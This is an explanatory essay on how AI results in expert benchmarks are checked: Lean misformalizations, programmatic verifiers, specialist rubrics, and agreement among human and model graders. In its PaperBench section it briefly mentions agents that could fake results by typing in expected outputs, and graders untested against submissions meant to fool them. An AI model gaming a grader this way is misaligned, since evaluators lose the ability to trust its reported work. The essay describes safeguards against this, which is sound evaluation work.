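*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes Google DeepMind's public collection of 7,559 Lean statements, of which 1,642 are open conjectures. Its contributors have fixed 291 misformalizations, or statements that don't have the intended meaning, equivalent to about 4% of the collection. This doesn't count any that remain unnoticed. Most were bad translations of an accurate sentence, which someone who knows Lean can find by comparing the two. But sometimes the original sentence is wrong or omits a condition that specialists take for granted, and finding the error requires knowledge of the subject.

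This happened with Erdős problem 124, which is about writing whole numbers as sums of powers. In November 2025, Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, proved it in Lean. In the discussion thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that collects Erdős's problems, confirmed that the proof was correct. However, Erdős had asked two versions of the question, and Aristotle solved the easier one, which Bloom put at the level of a competition problem. The harder version, from a 1996 paper, was still open. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao's explanation that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis, so the problem followed from a known result.

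The Lean statement had its own error, an unintended extra condition, but Aristotle's proof didn't use it. Otherwise the statement matched what Erdős wrote in 1997, so comparing the code with his text would not have revealed the real problem, and finding it required knowing the earlier paper.

Misstated problems are a small share of the collection but can be a large share of the problems a model appears to solve, because a model is much more likely to solve a problem that a mistake has made easy. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 statements contain mistakes that make them easy, and a model solves all 40 plus 3% of the other 960. Of the 69 problems it solves, 40 (58%) are misstated. Google DeepMind regularly runs its AlphaProof system on the collection, and *Formal Conjectures* reports that the proofs and disproofs it finds mostly reveal misformalizations.

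A formal statement is easier to trust if people write and review it before anyone has a proof. When mathematicians announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and a complex structure on the six-dimensional sphere, *Formal Conjectures* already contained both statements, and formal proofs confirmed both results. In *Fel's Conjecture on Syzygies of Numerical Semigroups* (2026), a system called AxiomProver wrote both the statement and the proof. The kernel checks that proof just as reliably, but readers have more reason to examine the statement.

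How long that takes depends on the subject. *OEIS Open* (2026), which tests models on conjectures about integer sequences, describes the risk of misformalization as relatively low for these conjectures because their statements use only whole numbers and elementary operations. The risk is greater when a statement depends on a long chain of definitions.

A long proof can have a short statement. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. One proves that the Riemann zeta function, which describes how the prime numbers are spread out, has no zeros in a certain strip. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that this manuscript is 199 pages long, but the formal statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function. Someone who knows the subject could check that statement quickly.

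Leech and colleagues report that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, but that four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three manuscripts. All three lacked Lean proofs, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*. This is only weak evidence that Lean works, because if 58% of the manuscripts had no Lean proof, three withdrawn at random would all lack one about one time in five.

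A formal proof also doesn't show whether a result is important or contains a new idea. Adamczewski and Bloom expect experts will need time to judge this, even for proofs their own test accepts.

### FrontierMath Erdős

Bloom had criticized the use of Erdős problems as a benchmark because many of them are obscure and turn out to be easy. For FrontierMath Erdős, he picked 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open on his site. A solution to any of the 68 had to be worth a paper in a high-level journal if a human had produced it.

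Fifty of the Lean statements came from *Formal Conjectures*. Epoch AI had an AI system write the other 18, and Bloom compared each one with the original problem. At the launch on September 1, 2026, Epoch AI said that its staff were not Lean experts and that it was looking for more reviewers. One bad statement could matter a great deal, because each conjecture is worth 1.5 percentage points, half of the best score at launch.

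Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with no internet access and limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% by disproving one conjecture and proving another, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 scored zero. Astra also disproved a third conjecture, which Erdős had posed in 1931, but the attempt cost $405, so it did not count.

Astra's lead is probably real, although two solutions to none could easily be luck on its own. When Epoch AI ran Astra again on the two problems it had solved, it solved one in all six attempts and the other in all four. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 problems at least once, at a total cost of more than $220,000.

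By October 29, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to Epoch AI's benchmark page. Many of these solutions came from OpenAI's October release. The 17 combine the results of many efforts without a common budget, so the total can't be compared with the launch scores. Later models may also have seen the solutions in training. Epoch AI can deal with this by comparing models only on the conjectures that were still open when their training data ended.

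A model can score low even if it can do the mathematics, because it must also write its proofs in Lean. An OpenAI model's disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture was 18 pages long, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep result that was not yet in Mathlib. A model could find a correct 18-page argument for one of the 68 conjectures, run out of money while writing the Lean version, and get no credit, which would be a false reject if the score is meant to measure mathematical ability.

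### Checking a solution nobody has

FrontierMath: Open Problems, another Epoch AI benchmark, avoids this extra work by asking for answers that an ordinary program can check. One problem was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a grid of 1s and −1s with 668 rows and 668 columns in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. Searching through all possible grids is hopeless, but checking one means comparing 222,778 pairs of rows, which a laptop can do in seconds. In August 2026, a researcher from Anthropic reported a solution and credited it to three people and Claude, according to the benchmark's change log.

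The checking program, or verifier, doesn't need an answer key because it tests the property that the problem asks for. This works when the solution is an object that is hard to find but easy to check, such as a matrix, a graph or a polynomial. When a problem asks for a construction that works for every whole number, the model submits an algorithm, and the verifier runs it on large numbers for which nobody knows a construction. Passing is strong evidence, but not proof, that the algorithm works for every whole number.

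A verifier can confirm that an object has the right properties, but it can't confirm that no such object exists. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* estimates that between 10% and 40% of the problems have no solution that the verifiers could accept. Nobody therefore knows the highest possible score, and Epoch AI lists which problems AI has solved instead of giving each model a percentage.

Epoch AI tests its verifiers on easier variants with known solutions, but in July 2026 it removed two problems because their verifiers could not detect correct solutions reliably enough. One problem was to find an algorithm that decides whether a knot can be untied by letting the string pass through itself once. The mathematician Daniel Litt, who helped choose the problems, warns in Epoch AI's published commentary that other verifiers may turn out to test something weaker than the problem requires. Epoch AI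 adds a solution to the total only after a mathematician confirms it.

### How far this reaches into algebraic topology

Knots are among the few topics in topology that suit a verifier, because a finite list of crossings describes a knot completely. Most of algebraic topology consists of general theorems about spaces, whose proofs need to be checked in Lean.

Mathlib has the basic vocabulary needed to start on Sucharit Sarkar's question from First Proof, including topological spaces, continuous deformations and contractibility. Someone would have to define his diagrams and the rule about crossings in Lean, build the space from them, and then ask whether it is contractible. A topologist would need to check those definitions. After that, nobody would have to check a model's list of diagrams for a missing one, because a proof that overlooked a diagram would not compile.

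The topology question in First Proof's first batch, about objects with built-in symmetry, would be much harder to state in Lean. Modern topology defines such objects in many steps, and every step would have to be in Mathlib or be written specially. In January 2026, Epoch AI said it was not using Lean in Open Problems partly because many subfields' foundations were missing. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works with Lean, pointed out in the thread on problem 124 that the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture equates two quantities, and that Mathlib defined neither. Over half of the statements in *Formal Conjectures* come from number theory and combinatorics, partly because the definitions are already in Mathlib.

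Missing groundwork became a smaller obstacle in the autumn of 2026. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, from Anthropic, describes how one researcher directed dozens of AI agents to produce a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* reports that its agents took 24 days to formalize the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof fills about 15,000 pages. That is about 625 pages a day, while a First Proof referee managed about 20. Running dozens of agents takes a lot of computing, so the saving in money is smaller than in time. Still, a team that needs a missing theorem no longer has to expect years of work by hand.

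Experts still have to check the definitions in these projects, and topology needs more of this checking than Fermat's Last Theorem does. Fermat's statement involves only whole numbers, addition and powers, so it doesn't matter if the agents defined some intermediate object strangely, because the kernel has still confirmed that the final statement follows. The classification of finite simple groups is harder to check because its statement has to list every family and 26 exceptions, and an error in one of those definitions would change the theorem. In algebraic topology, the theorem is usually about the complicated objects themselves. Agents can write the definitions, but a topologist has to read them before a proof that uses them can count as an answer to the original question. Later problems can then use the same definitions.

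## Scoring rubrics written by specialists

A formal statement in Lean defines in advance what counts as an answer, but nobody can write one for a treatment plan or an explanation of how a dye absorbs light. For work like this, a specialist can write a rubric that another person or a model then applies.

The rubric supplies some of the knowledge a grader would otherwise need. Judging the quality of an account of a chemical synthesis takes a chemist, but someone who knows much less chemistry can check whether the account says that potassium and sodium salts lead to different products.

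### A chemistry item, point by point

FrontierScience is a set of science problems from OpenAI. For its Research part, 45 scientists wrote more than 200 problems, each meant to take a researcher at least three to five hours, and OpenAI published 60 of them. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *FrontierScience* that at least two other experts reviewed each problem along with its rubric. If the writer and a reviewer could not agree, the problem was dropped.

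One problem concerns nickel phthalocyanine, one of a family of dyes. Its molecule is a large ring of four identical sections linked by four nitrogen atoms, with a nickel atom in the middle. The task is to explain how chemists can modify the linking nitrogens and how this changes the molecule's electronic structure, spectra and reactivity. These properties depend largely on the number of electrons shared around the ring, and a ring with 18 is stable while one with 16 is highly reactive.

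The rubric is worth 10 points. OpenAI's *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) shows six of its criteria with the marks for a sample response. Each criterion is worth one point, with half a point for a partial answer:

| Topic | What earns the full point | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional synthesis | It forms all the links in one step, which gives little control over them | 1 |
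| New synthesis | It uses a thiolate (a sulfur compound), and the size of the metal ion affects the product | 0 |
| Magnetic resonance spectra | What the signals reveal about rings with 16 and 17 electrons | 0.5 |
| Electrochemistry | How rings with 16, 17 and 18 electrons turn into one another | 0.5 |
| Light absorption | Why the 16-electron ring absorbs weakly and the 17-electron ring absorbs in the near infrared | 0.5 |
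| Reactivity | How the 16-electron ring reacts with hydroxide and hydrazine, and why | 0 |

The response earns 2.5 of these six points. A response needs 7 out of 10 to count as a success. Even with full marks on the remaining four points, this one would reach only 6.5, so it fails.

A model's score is the share of its responses that reach 7 points, so models can rank differently than they would by average points. A model that earned 6.5 on every problem would score 0%, while one that earned 7 on half the problems and nothing on the rest would score 50%, despite averaging 3.5 points. At launch in December 2025, GPT-5.2 had the highest score, 25%.

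GPT-5 reads the problem, the rubric and the response, then grades the response against each criterion and returns a total. The guidelines for problem writers required human and model totals to be within half a point of each other. That is close agreement on a 10-point scale, but a half-point difference can turn a pass at 7 into a fail at 6.5.

### PaperBench's tree of requirements

A task that takes days needs a rubric with more than ten points. In *PaperBench*, also from OpenAI, an AI agent must replicate a machine-learning paper by writing all the code from scratch. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) divided the work on 20 papers into 8,316 requirements, each small enough for an expert who knew the paper to check in less than 15 minutes. They wrote each paper's rubric with one of its authors, which took several weeks per paper.

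Each requirement tests whether the right code exists, whether it ran, or whether its results match the paper's. The grading program first runs the agent's code on a fresh machine, so the agent can't just type in the expected results.

The requirements form a tree. The whole replication branches into the paper's main contributions, these branch into experiments, and so on down to single requirements, which pass or fail. Each branch's score is the weighted average of the scores directly below it. Suppose a paper has two contributions, A with weight 3 and B with weight 1, and each has three requirements:

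| Requirement | Weight | Contribution A | Contribution B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code written | 1 | pass | pass |
| Code ran | 1 | pass | pass |
| Results match | 2 | fail | pass |

A scores (1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.5, and B scores 1. The replication score is (3 × 0.5 + 1 × 1)/4 = 62.5%. The one failure lowered the score by 37.5 points, because it has half the weight within A and A has three quarters of the total weight. The same failure in B would have lowered it by 12.5 points. The weights reflect how important a result is to the paper, which its author is well placed to judge, rather than how hard the result is to reproduce.

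Grading one attempt by hand took experts tens of hours, so a model does the grading. To test model graders, Starace and colleagues graded attempts at five papers by hand and compared their grades with the models' on each requirement. OpenAI's o3-mini agreed with the human grade 83% of the time and cost $66 per paper, while the larger o1 agreed 84% of the time and cost $830. Random guessing would have agreed about half the time.

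A typical paper has about 416 requirements, so 83% accuracy means about 70 wrong grades per attempt. Wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected requirements partly cancel out in the total score, so it can be more accurate than the individual grades. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that the grader is less accurate than an expert and can give different grades when run again. They had not tested it on submissions designed to fool it.

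The scores from 2025 are mainly of historical interest. In the main test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet led with 21.0%, but o1 reached 24.4% in a second setup that kept agents from stopping early. On three of the papers, people who had or were studying for machine-learning PhDs scored 41.4% after 48 hours, taking the best of three attempts, compared with 26.6% for o1. The original code for nearly all the papers is online, so newer models may have been trained on it. Some newer tests, such as the two from NeurIPS submissions described earlier, avoid this by using questions that have no published paper.

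### HealthBench's negative points

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, has criteria that subtract points, because a medical response can do harm as well as fall short. OpenAI built it with 262 physicians, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. The benchmark has 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria. The model being tested writes the next reply in each conversation, and a grader decides which criteria the reply meets.

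*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) sets out the scoring. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and

conversation score = (points for all criteria met) / (total of the positive points)

Suppose someone who takes a blood thinner asks about painkillers, and the rubric has four criteria:

- Warns that some painkillers interact with blood thinners: 9 points.
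- Suggests a safer alternative: 6 points.
- Asks about kidney disease: 5 points.
- Recommends a dose without asking about kidney disease: −8 points.

The positive points total 20. If a reply gives the warning and suggests an alternative but recommends a dose without asking, it scores (9 + 6 − 8)/20 = 0.35. A reply that only recommends the dose scores −8/20 = −0.40. A model's final score is the average over all conversations, or zero if that average is negative. Scores for individual conversations can stay negative, so one dangerous reply can cancel the credit from a good one.

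HealthBench's grader is GPT-4.1. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that the grader agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other, and both rates were between 55% and 75%. Its macro F1 score, which gives equal weight to "met" and "not met" verdicts, was 0.709. Physicians judged 77% of the criteria met, so a grader that always answered "met" would look accurate but have a macro F1 of only about 0.44.

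The grader can match the physicians' level of agreement and still be wrong, because the physicians often disagreed with each other. Physicians who graded the same criterion for the same reply disagreed in 22.5% of 29,511 cases. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing in the conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Adding the missing details could therefore reduce disagreement, but only slightly, because these problems explained about 3% of the variation.

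OpenAI's 2026 follow-up, *HealthBench Professional*, uses tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT in their work. At least three physicians wrote and revised each rubric over three rounds. More review per criterion should mean fewer bad criteria, but each task has only about two criteria, compared with about 11 in HealthBench.

### XpertBench and other professions

*XpertBench* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to finance, law, education and other fields. The set comes from ByteDance and has 1,346 tasks. A language model drafted each rubric from an expert's reference answer. An expert then revised the draft and weighted each criterion from 1 to 10, and a second expert reviewed the result. Every criterion is either met or not, and the score is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight.

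One task is to compare the finances of the defense companies Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman. Its 12 criteria have a total weight of 105. One criterion, with a weight of 10, requires the response to give Lockheed's 2023 ratio of new orders to sales as 1.16, within 2%. A response that missed only the two criteria for the companies' order ratios would score 85/105, or 81%. Anyone could check most of these criteria, because the financial analyst who wrote them did the calculations beforehand.

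The grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also receives one response that experts have already graded, with their reasons for each mark. Liu and colleagues compared its preferences between responses with those of human experts. The rate of agreement minus the rate of disagreement was 52 percentage points. If there were no ties, they agreed 76% of the time and disagreed 24%. On a subset of 245 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, with 66.2%.

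### How much the choice of grader matters

If a rubric contains the expert's judgment, who applies it should matter little. Lin (2026) tested this in August in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, using 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. GPT-5.6 Sol read the official exam documents and extracted a rubric for each question, including the official answer where there was one. Two cheaper models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, then answered the questions at three levels of reasoning effort, producing six sets of answers. Lin added a blank set and a set of official answers. Each of the six combinations of model and effort then graded all eight sets three times, giving 3,456 grades.

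Differences between the answers accounted for 95.6% of the variance in the scores of the six model-written sets. The choice of grader accounted for 0.2%, and the rest came from particular graders being stricter or more lenient on particular answers. More reasoning effort raised GPT-5.6 Luna's scores as a test-taker by up to 14 percentage points but barely changed the marks it gave as a grader. Stronger models, including Claude Opus 5, gave nearly the same marks as the cheap ones.

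Lin then removed parts of the rubric for 12 of the questions and had the same answers graded again. Reliability, measured as the share of the variance in scores that came from real differences between answers, was 0.880 with the full rubric. It was 0.888 when Lin removed the detailed criteria but kept the official answer, so the criteria had added nothing measurable. Removing the official answer too lowered reliability to 0.628 and raised scores by about seven percentage points. The graders could still tell good answers from bad on a mathematics question, which they could solve themselves. On questions that could only be checked against the official answer, the differences between scores shrank to about a third of their former size.

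Lin's title slightly overstates this result. No human graded the answers, so the experiment shows that the models agreed with one another but not that an examiner would agree with them. The models gave the blank answers zero and the official answers 99%, but those are the easiest cases to grade. The best test-taker averaged 93%, so the questions were also much easier than research problems.

*When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared three graders of different strengths on 490 pairs of correct and false answers to medical questions. With a general rubric, the results depended heavily on the grader. Rubrics that listed specific medical facts narrowed the gap between graders. Removing the fact-checking criteria from the most detailed rubrics raised the share of difficult pairs with tied scores from 3.6% to 39%.

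### Errors outside the criteria

A grader who only checks the facts listed in a rubric will miss a mistake about anything else. Farrow and colleagues measured how often this happens in HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and a third medical set, LiveMedBench. They took responses by OpenAI's o3 and had another model insert a single error into each, such as a wrong dose or an invented study. Clinicians reviewed 117 of the HealthBench pairs of original and altered responses. In 80% of their reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or the patient's care.

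In all three sets, the most common result was an unchanged score. Farrow and colleagues measured how often the original response scored higher than the altered one, counting a tie as half. On this measure, 1 means perfect detection and 0.5 means no detection. HealthBench got 0.599, and HealthBench Professional was close to 0.5, probably because it has so few criteria per task. Wrong doses were among the errors the rubrics detected least often, although the clinicians agreed they were serious. Criteria are written before the response exists, so they can't list every wrong number a model might give.

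Farrow and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to add a criterion for each type of error. With these criteria, the grader caught 91% of the invented evidence and 62% of the treatment errors, but it also flagged real studies as invented, especially those published after its training data ended. Writing the criteria also requires knowing the likely errors in advance.

The second remedy was to break each response into separate claims and search for evidence on each one. On 380 pairs that the rubrics had scored equally, this method flagged about 78% of the inserted errors. It also flagged claims in 55% of the original responses. Some of those flags may be correct, since nobody had checked the originals. Still, a hospital that relied on this method would have to review more than half of all responses by hand.

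### Valid answers the author did not foresee

Good work can also lose points under a rubric. One criterion in the dye problem requires a particular thiolate method that the question doesn't name. If another method also works, a response that describes it gets no credit for that criterion.

The defense-company rubric has a similar weakness. One criterion requires the response to attribute Northrop's higher cash conversion to better working capital management. Cash conversion is free cash flow divided by earnings, so a one-time charge that lowered earnings would also raise it. An analyst who gave that explanation would lose 7 of the 105 points, even if it was correct.

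The usual remedy is to have other specialists review the rubric, as FrontierScience, XpertBench and HealthBench Professional do. A stronger check would be to have a specialist solve the problem without seeing the rubric. If a sound solution scored badly, the rubric would be too narrow. Wang and colleagues did not have human experts attempt their problems, so it is unknown how many valid answers their rubrics reject.

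Another option is to give the grader a reference answer and fewer detailed criteria. In Lin's experiment, this raised scores by 1.6 percentage points and did not make grading less reliable. But the experiment used exam questions, and recognizing an unfamiliar solution to a research problem takes more knowledge.

### Credit for saying the right words

The sample response to the dye problem earned 1.5 of its 2.5 points for general remarks on magnetic resonance, electrochemistry and light absorption. For each of these topics, the rubric gives half a point for describing basic patterns without explaining them. The 7-point threshold limits the effect of this partial credit. Even if every criterion offered half credit, a response that earned only that would get 5 points and fail.

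PaperBench runs an agent's code to check whether it works. In a cheaper version, the grader only reads the code and decides whether it looks right. The same o1 agent scored 43.4% on that version and 24.4% on the full one. This gap shows how much credit an agent can earn before anyone knows whether its code works. It doesn't measure the grader's mistakes, because matching a paper's results is harder than writing plausible code.

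A response can also earn points by saying very little. XpertBench's sample law rubric has 13 equally weighted criteria, and three of them only require the response to avoid an error, such as confusing a pledge of unpaid invoices with a transfer of them. If the rubric is applied literally, a blank response meets all three and scores 3/13, or 23%. HealthBench deducts points for mistakes instead of awarding points for avoiding them, so a blank response scores zero.

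### Mistakes in the rubric

FrontierScience instructs its model grader to treat the rubric as "the gold standard" even if the rubric seems wrong. This keeps grading consistent, but any mistake in the rubric affects every response graded with it.

One of XpertBench's published rubrics contradicts itself. The task is to estimate the size of the DNA fragments inserted into 20 plasmids, which are small rings of DNA. One criterion puts the smallest insert at 19,000 base pairs or more, but another includes a sample calculation of 15,500 for one plasmid. A careful response that reports one consistent set of sizes could therefore lose points.

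Another published example pairs a task with the wrong rubric. The task is to write a dialogue between Confucius and Socrates about death, but the rubric is for a lesson on reading digital clocks. The mix-up may exist only in the paper's appendix, but if it is also in the evaluation set, an excellent dialogue would score close to zero.

Both examples come from a set in which a second expert reviewed every rubric and senior experts rechecked about 30% of the tasks, so review doesn't catch everything. FrontierScience also discarded or substantially changed problems on which OpenAI's models scored well. Such a difficulty filter tends to keep faulty rubrics, just as it keeps wrong answer keys.

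## Who counts as an expert, and how far experts agree

The knowledge needed to grade an expert-level item usually belongs to a small subfield, and a doctorate in the wider subject is a weak guide to whether someone has it. The two experts who let through XpertBench's self-contradicting plasmid rubric may both have known plenty of biology but never measured a plasmid. Even Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, wasn't equipped for FrontierMath problems outside his area.

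Sometimes the missing knowledge is practical. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects, such as floor plans and product designs. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* describes an architecture project in which GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was flawed. A grader had to open the 3D model in the right software and inspect it to notice the problem.

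### Choosing graders

Credentials are the easiest sign of expertise to check. Scale Labs' *Professional Reasoning Benchmark*, a set of 1,100 finance and law questions, had 182 contributors. Those in law needed a law degree, and those in finance needed a professional charter, a master's degree or at least six years of experience. But the questions cover 114 countries, and a degree in one country's law is of limited use for grading questions about another's.

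Years of work are a better sign that someone knows what clients and employers accept. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of professional work in 44 occupations, required at least four years of experience in the occupation, and the average was 14. Applicants also had to pass an interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. Fewer than 10% qualified to contribute tasks to the full set.

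Asking an item's author to nominate graders, as in First Proof, is probably the best way to find graders in the right subfield, because authors know who has worked on similar questions. But the people they suggest may share their opinions.

A qualifying test can measure grading ability directly only if candidates have to grade something. A quiz on the instructions mostly shows that candidates have read them. A more useful test would give them responses with known faults, like the errors Farrow and colleagues inserted into medical answers, and count how many they catch. Someone already trusted in the subfield would have to prepare it. OpenAI used a similar but slower process for GDPval, in which its researchers read all the early tasks themselves and made reviewers of the experts whose work was consistently good.

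Evaluators often have to use graders whose expertise is close to a task's subject but not an exact match. In BenGER, a test of German legal reasoning, nobody could blindly grade answers in an area of law they had written tasks for. This kept the grading independent, but it also meant that the two people who wrote the criminal-law tasks graded civil and public law. The main agreement figures pool their grades with everyone else's, so they don't show how much the inexact match reduced accuracy.

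### Three measures of agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of responses to which two graders give the same grade. It can look high just because nearly all the responses deserve the same grade. Suppose two graders mark 100 responses as follows:

| | Grader B: correct | Grader B: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Grader A: correct** | 88 | 5 |
| **Grader A: wrong** | 5 | 2 |

They agree on 90 responses. But each of them marked 93 as correct, and two people who handed out 93 "correct" grades at random would both say "correct" 86.5% of the time (0.93 × 0.93) and both say "wrong" 0.5% of the time (0.07 × 0.07). They would agree on 87% without reading anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

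κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The graders agreed on 90% of the responses, but 87% agreement would be expected by chance, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87) = 0.23, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Of the 12 responses that at least one grader marked wrong, they agreed on only two. If each grader had marked half of the responses correct, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80.

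Expert-level sets are often lopsided in the other direction, with nearly all responses wrong, which has the same effect. Agreement percentages from different sets are therefore hard to compare. Scale Labs reports that two experts applying its rubrics agreed 79.6% of the time. That corresponds to a kappa of about 0.59 if they judged half of the criteria met, but only 0.36 if they judged 80% met. HealthBench's physicians, who judged 77% of criteria met, were close to the lower figure.

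For scores on a scale, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between responses. If *R* is the variance between responses and *G* is the variance from everything that makes graders score the same response differently, then

reliability of one grader = *R* / (*R* + *G*)

reliability of the average of *k* graders = *R* / (*R* + *G*/*k*)

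Averaging helps because the graders' quirks partly cancel out. It does nothing about a mistake they all make.

### German law exams

*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement between graders on exam-style cases, in which the solver has to work out how the law applies to a set of facts. It used 15 cases with three solutions each: one by a person working alone, one by a person using AI and one by an AI system. Three graders who didn't know where the solutions came from scored each one out of 100, with a pass mark of 50. The person who wrote the case also graded its solutions.

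The highest and lowest of the three blind scores were 23.9 points apart on average. A typical solution might get 42 (a fail) from one grader and 66 (a clear pass) from another.

A single grader's reliability was 0.63, so 37% of the variation in scores came from the graders. Averaging three graders' scores divides that variation by three and raises the reliability to 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.37/3) = 0.84, which matches the figure Nagl and colleagues report. By the same formula, reaching 0.90 would take six graders.

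Reliability also depends on what people are grading. A single grader's reliability was 0.71 on solutions people wrote alone and 0.46 on solutions they wrote with AI. AI help may have made the solutions more similar in quality. If so, the same amount of disagreement between graders would lower the reliability, because there was less real variation to detect.

Nagl and colleagues consider the spread of grades in BenGER comparable to that in an earlier study by Hufeld, in which 23 graders scored 15 beginners' law exams. On Germany's 18-point scale, the average gap between the highest and lowest grade was 5.2 points in BenGER and 6.47 in Hufeld's study. But 23 graders will nearly always produce a wider range than three. If the grades were roughly normally distributed, the standard deviation was about 3.1 points for BenGER's graders and 1.7 for Hufeld's, so BenGER's graders disagreed almost twice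 as much. This could be because they were at about the level of the first state examination, which German law students take at the end of their degree, or because their cases were harder than Hufeld's.

Nagl and colleagues also tested whether a model could replace one of the five people who graded blind. The test leaves out one person at a time and checks whether the model's scores or that person's are closer to the remaining graders' scores. The model gets a small allowance because it is cheaper. It passes if a statistical test shows that it does at least as well as half of the people.

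GPT-5.4-mini matched three of the five on human-written solutions and passed, but it matched none on AI-written ones. The results were the same when the standard was the case author's grade instead of the other graders' scores.

The small sample partly explains the failure, since even a good model could fail with so few solutions. There were only 15 AI-written solutions, and each person had graded about nine of them, while the test's designers recommend 50 to 100. But the model's estimated chance of doing at least as well as a human grader also fell, from 62% on human-written solutions to 41% on AI-written ones, so some of the drop is probably real. The drop matters because an evaluation set consists mostly of AI-written responses.

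### Blind comparisons in GDPval

Many professional tasks have no established marking scheme like the one for German law exams, so GDPval's graders compare pieces of work instead of scoring each one. A professional from the relevant occupation sees the request, any reference files and two or more unlabeled pieces of work, one of them by a human professional, and ranks the pieces. The model gets 1 if the grader prefers its work, 0 if the grader prefers the human's, and 0.5 for a tie.

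For each pair of graders, agreement is 1 minus the difference between their scores, so a win from one grader and a tie from the other count as half an agreement. On the 220 public tasks, professionals agreed with one another 70.8% of the time, and OpenAI's automated grader agreed with them 65.7% of the time. Two people flipping coins would agree 50% of the time, so both figures are less impressive than they look. Patwardhan and colleagues say that Cohen's kappa is less suitable for ordered scores like these, although a weighted version exists for that purpose.

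They also had other professionals re-rate tasks that GPT-5 had lost. In 23% of these second ratings, the professional preferred GPT-5's work.

Such disagreement pulls the results toward an even split, so a model that is behind the professionals will look closer to them than it is. Suppose a model's work is better than the professionals' on 30% of tasks, and graders pick the wrong winner a fifth of the time. Out of 100 tasks, the model keeps 24 of its 30 wins and is wrongly given 14 of its 70 losses, so it appears to win 38%. The effect is probably smaller for weak models, because graders agreed more about those.

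The graders may also have responded to appearance. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 won 48% of the time when the work was a PowerPoint file and 14% when it was plain text. Patwardhan and colleagues found that Claude was particularly good at layout. But slides and plain text come from different occupations and kinds of task, so layout may not explain the whole gap.

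Later versions have mostly replaced the professional graders with models. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs the 220 public tasks as GDPval-AA, which pits models against each other and converts the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. The first version used a single model as the grader. systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2* reports that the June 2026 revision reset the scale so that the human professionals' work sits at about 1,000. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 2.1 uses a panel of model graders and sets the scale by a DeepSeek model instead. A rating above the professionals' now means that other models, rather than professionals, preferred the work.

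Model graders can agree with one another more than professionals do. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which also uses GDPval tasks, three models gave the same verdict 72% to 77% of the time, with no half credit for ties. Higher agreement doesn't make them better graders, because models may share preferences and miss the same errors.

OpenAI uses its own successor, GDPval v2, internally. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) says GDPval v2 has longer assignments, drawn from projects in consulting, finance and design.

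### Executive decisions

*EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) uses questions with no single right answer. The researchers selected 47 people with business experience in Europe, using CVs and interviews, and asked them to write questions based on cases they had worked on. In one of the 413 questions, the head of a German grocery chain must choose between opening 300 stores in Italy, entering a joint venture there, and investing mainly at home with a small Italian trial. Each question has a checklist of five to ten points that a good answer should cover.

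Two graders read six models' responses to each question. They scored each response from 1 to 5 on five qualities, marked it against the checklist, and ranked the six responses. For one response to the grocery question, the first grader's quality scores averaged 4.2 and the second's averaged 1.8, but their checklist totals were close, at 2 and 1.5 points out of 8.

The whole set shows the same pattern. The correlation between the two graders was 0.29 for the quality scores and 0.52 for the checklist. For the rankings, Arnal and colleagues use Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two graders put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau was 0.34, so if there were no ties, two graders ranking six responses agreed on the order of about 10 of the 15 pairs.

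Each grader was much more consistent with themselves, with a tau of 0.77 between their ranking of the responses and the ranking implied by their own quality scores. Arnal and colleagues treat this as a sign of careful grading. It may be, but the same consistency would appear if graders who liked a response scored it highly on everything.

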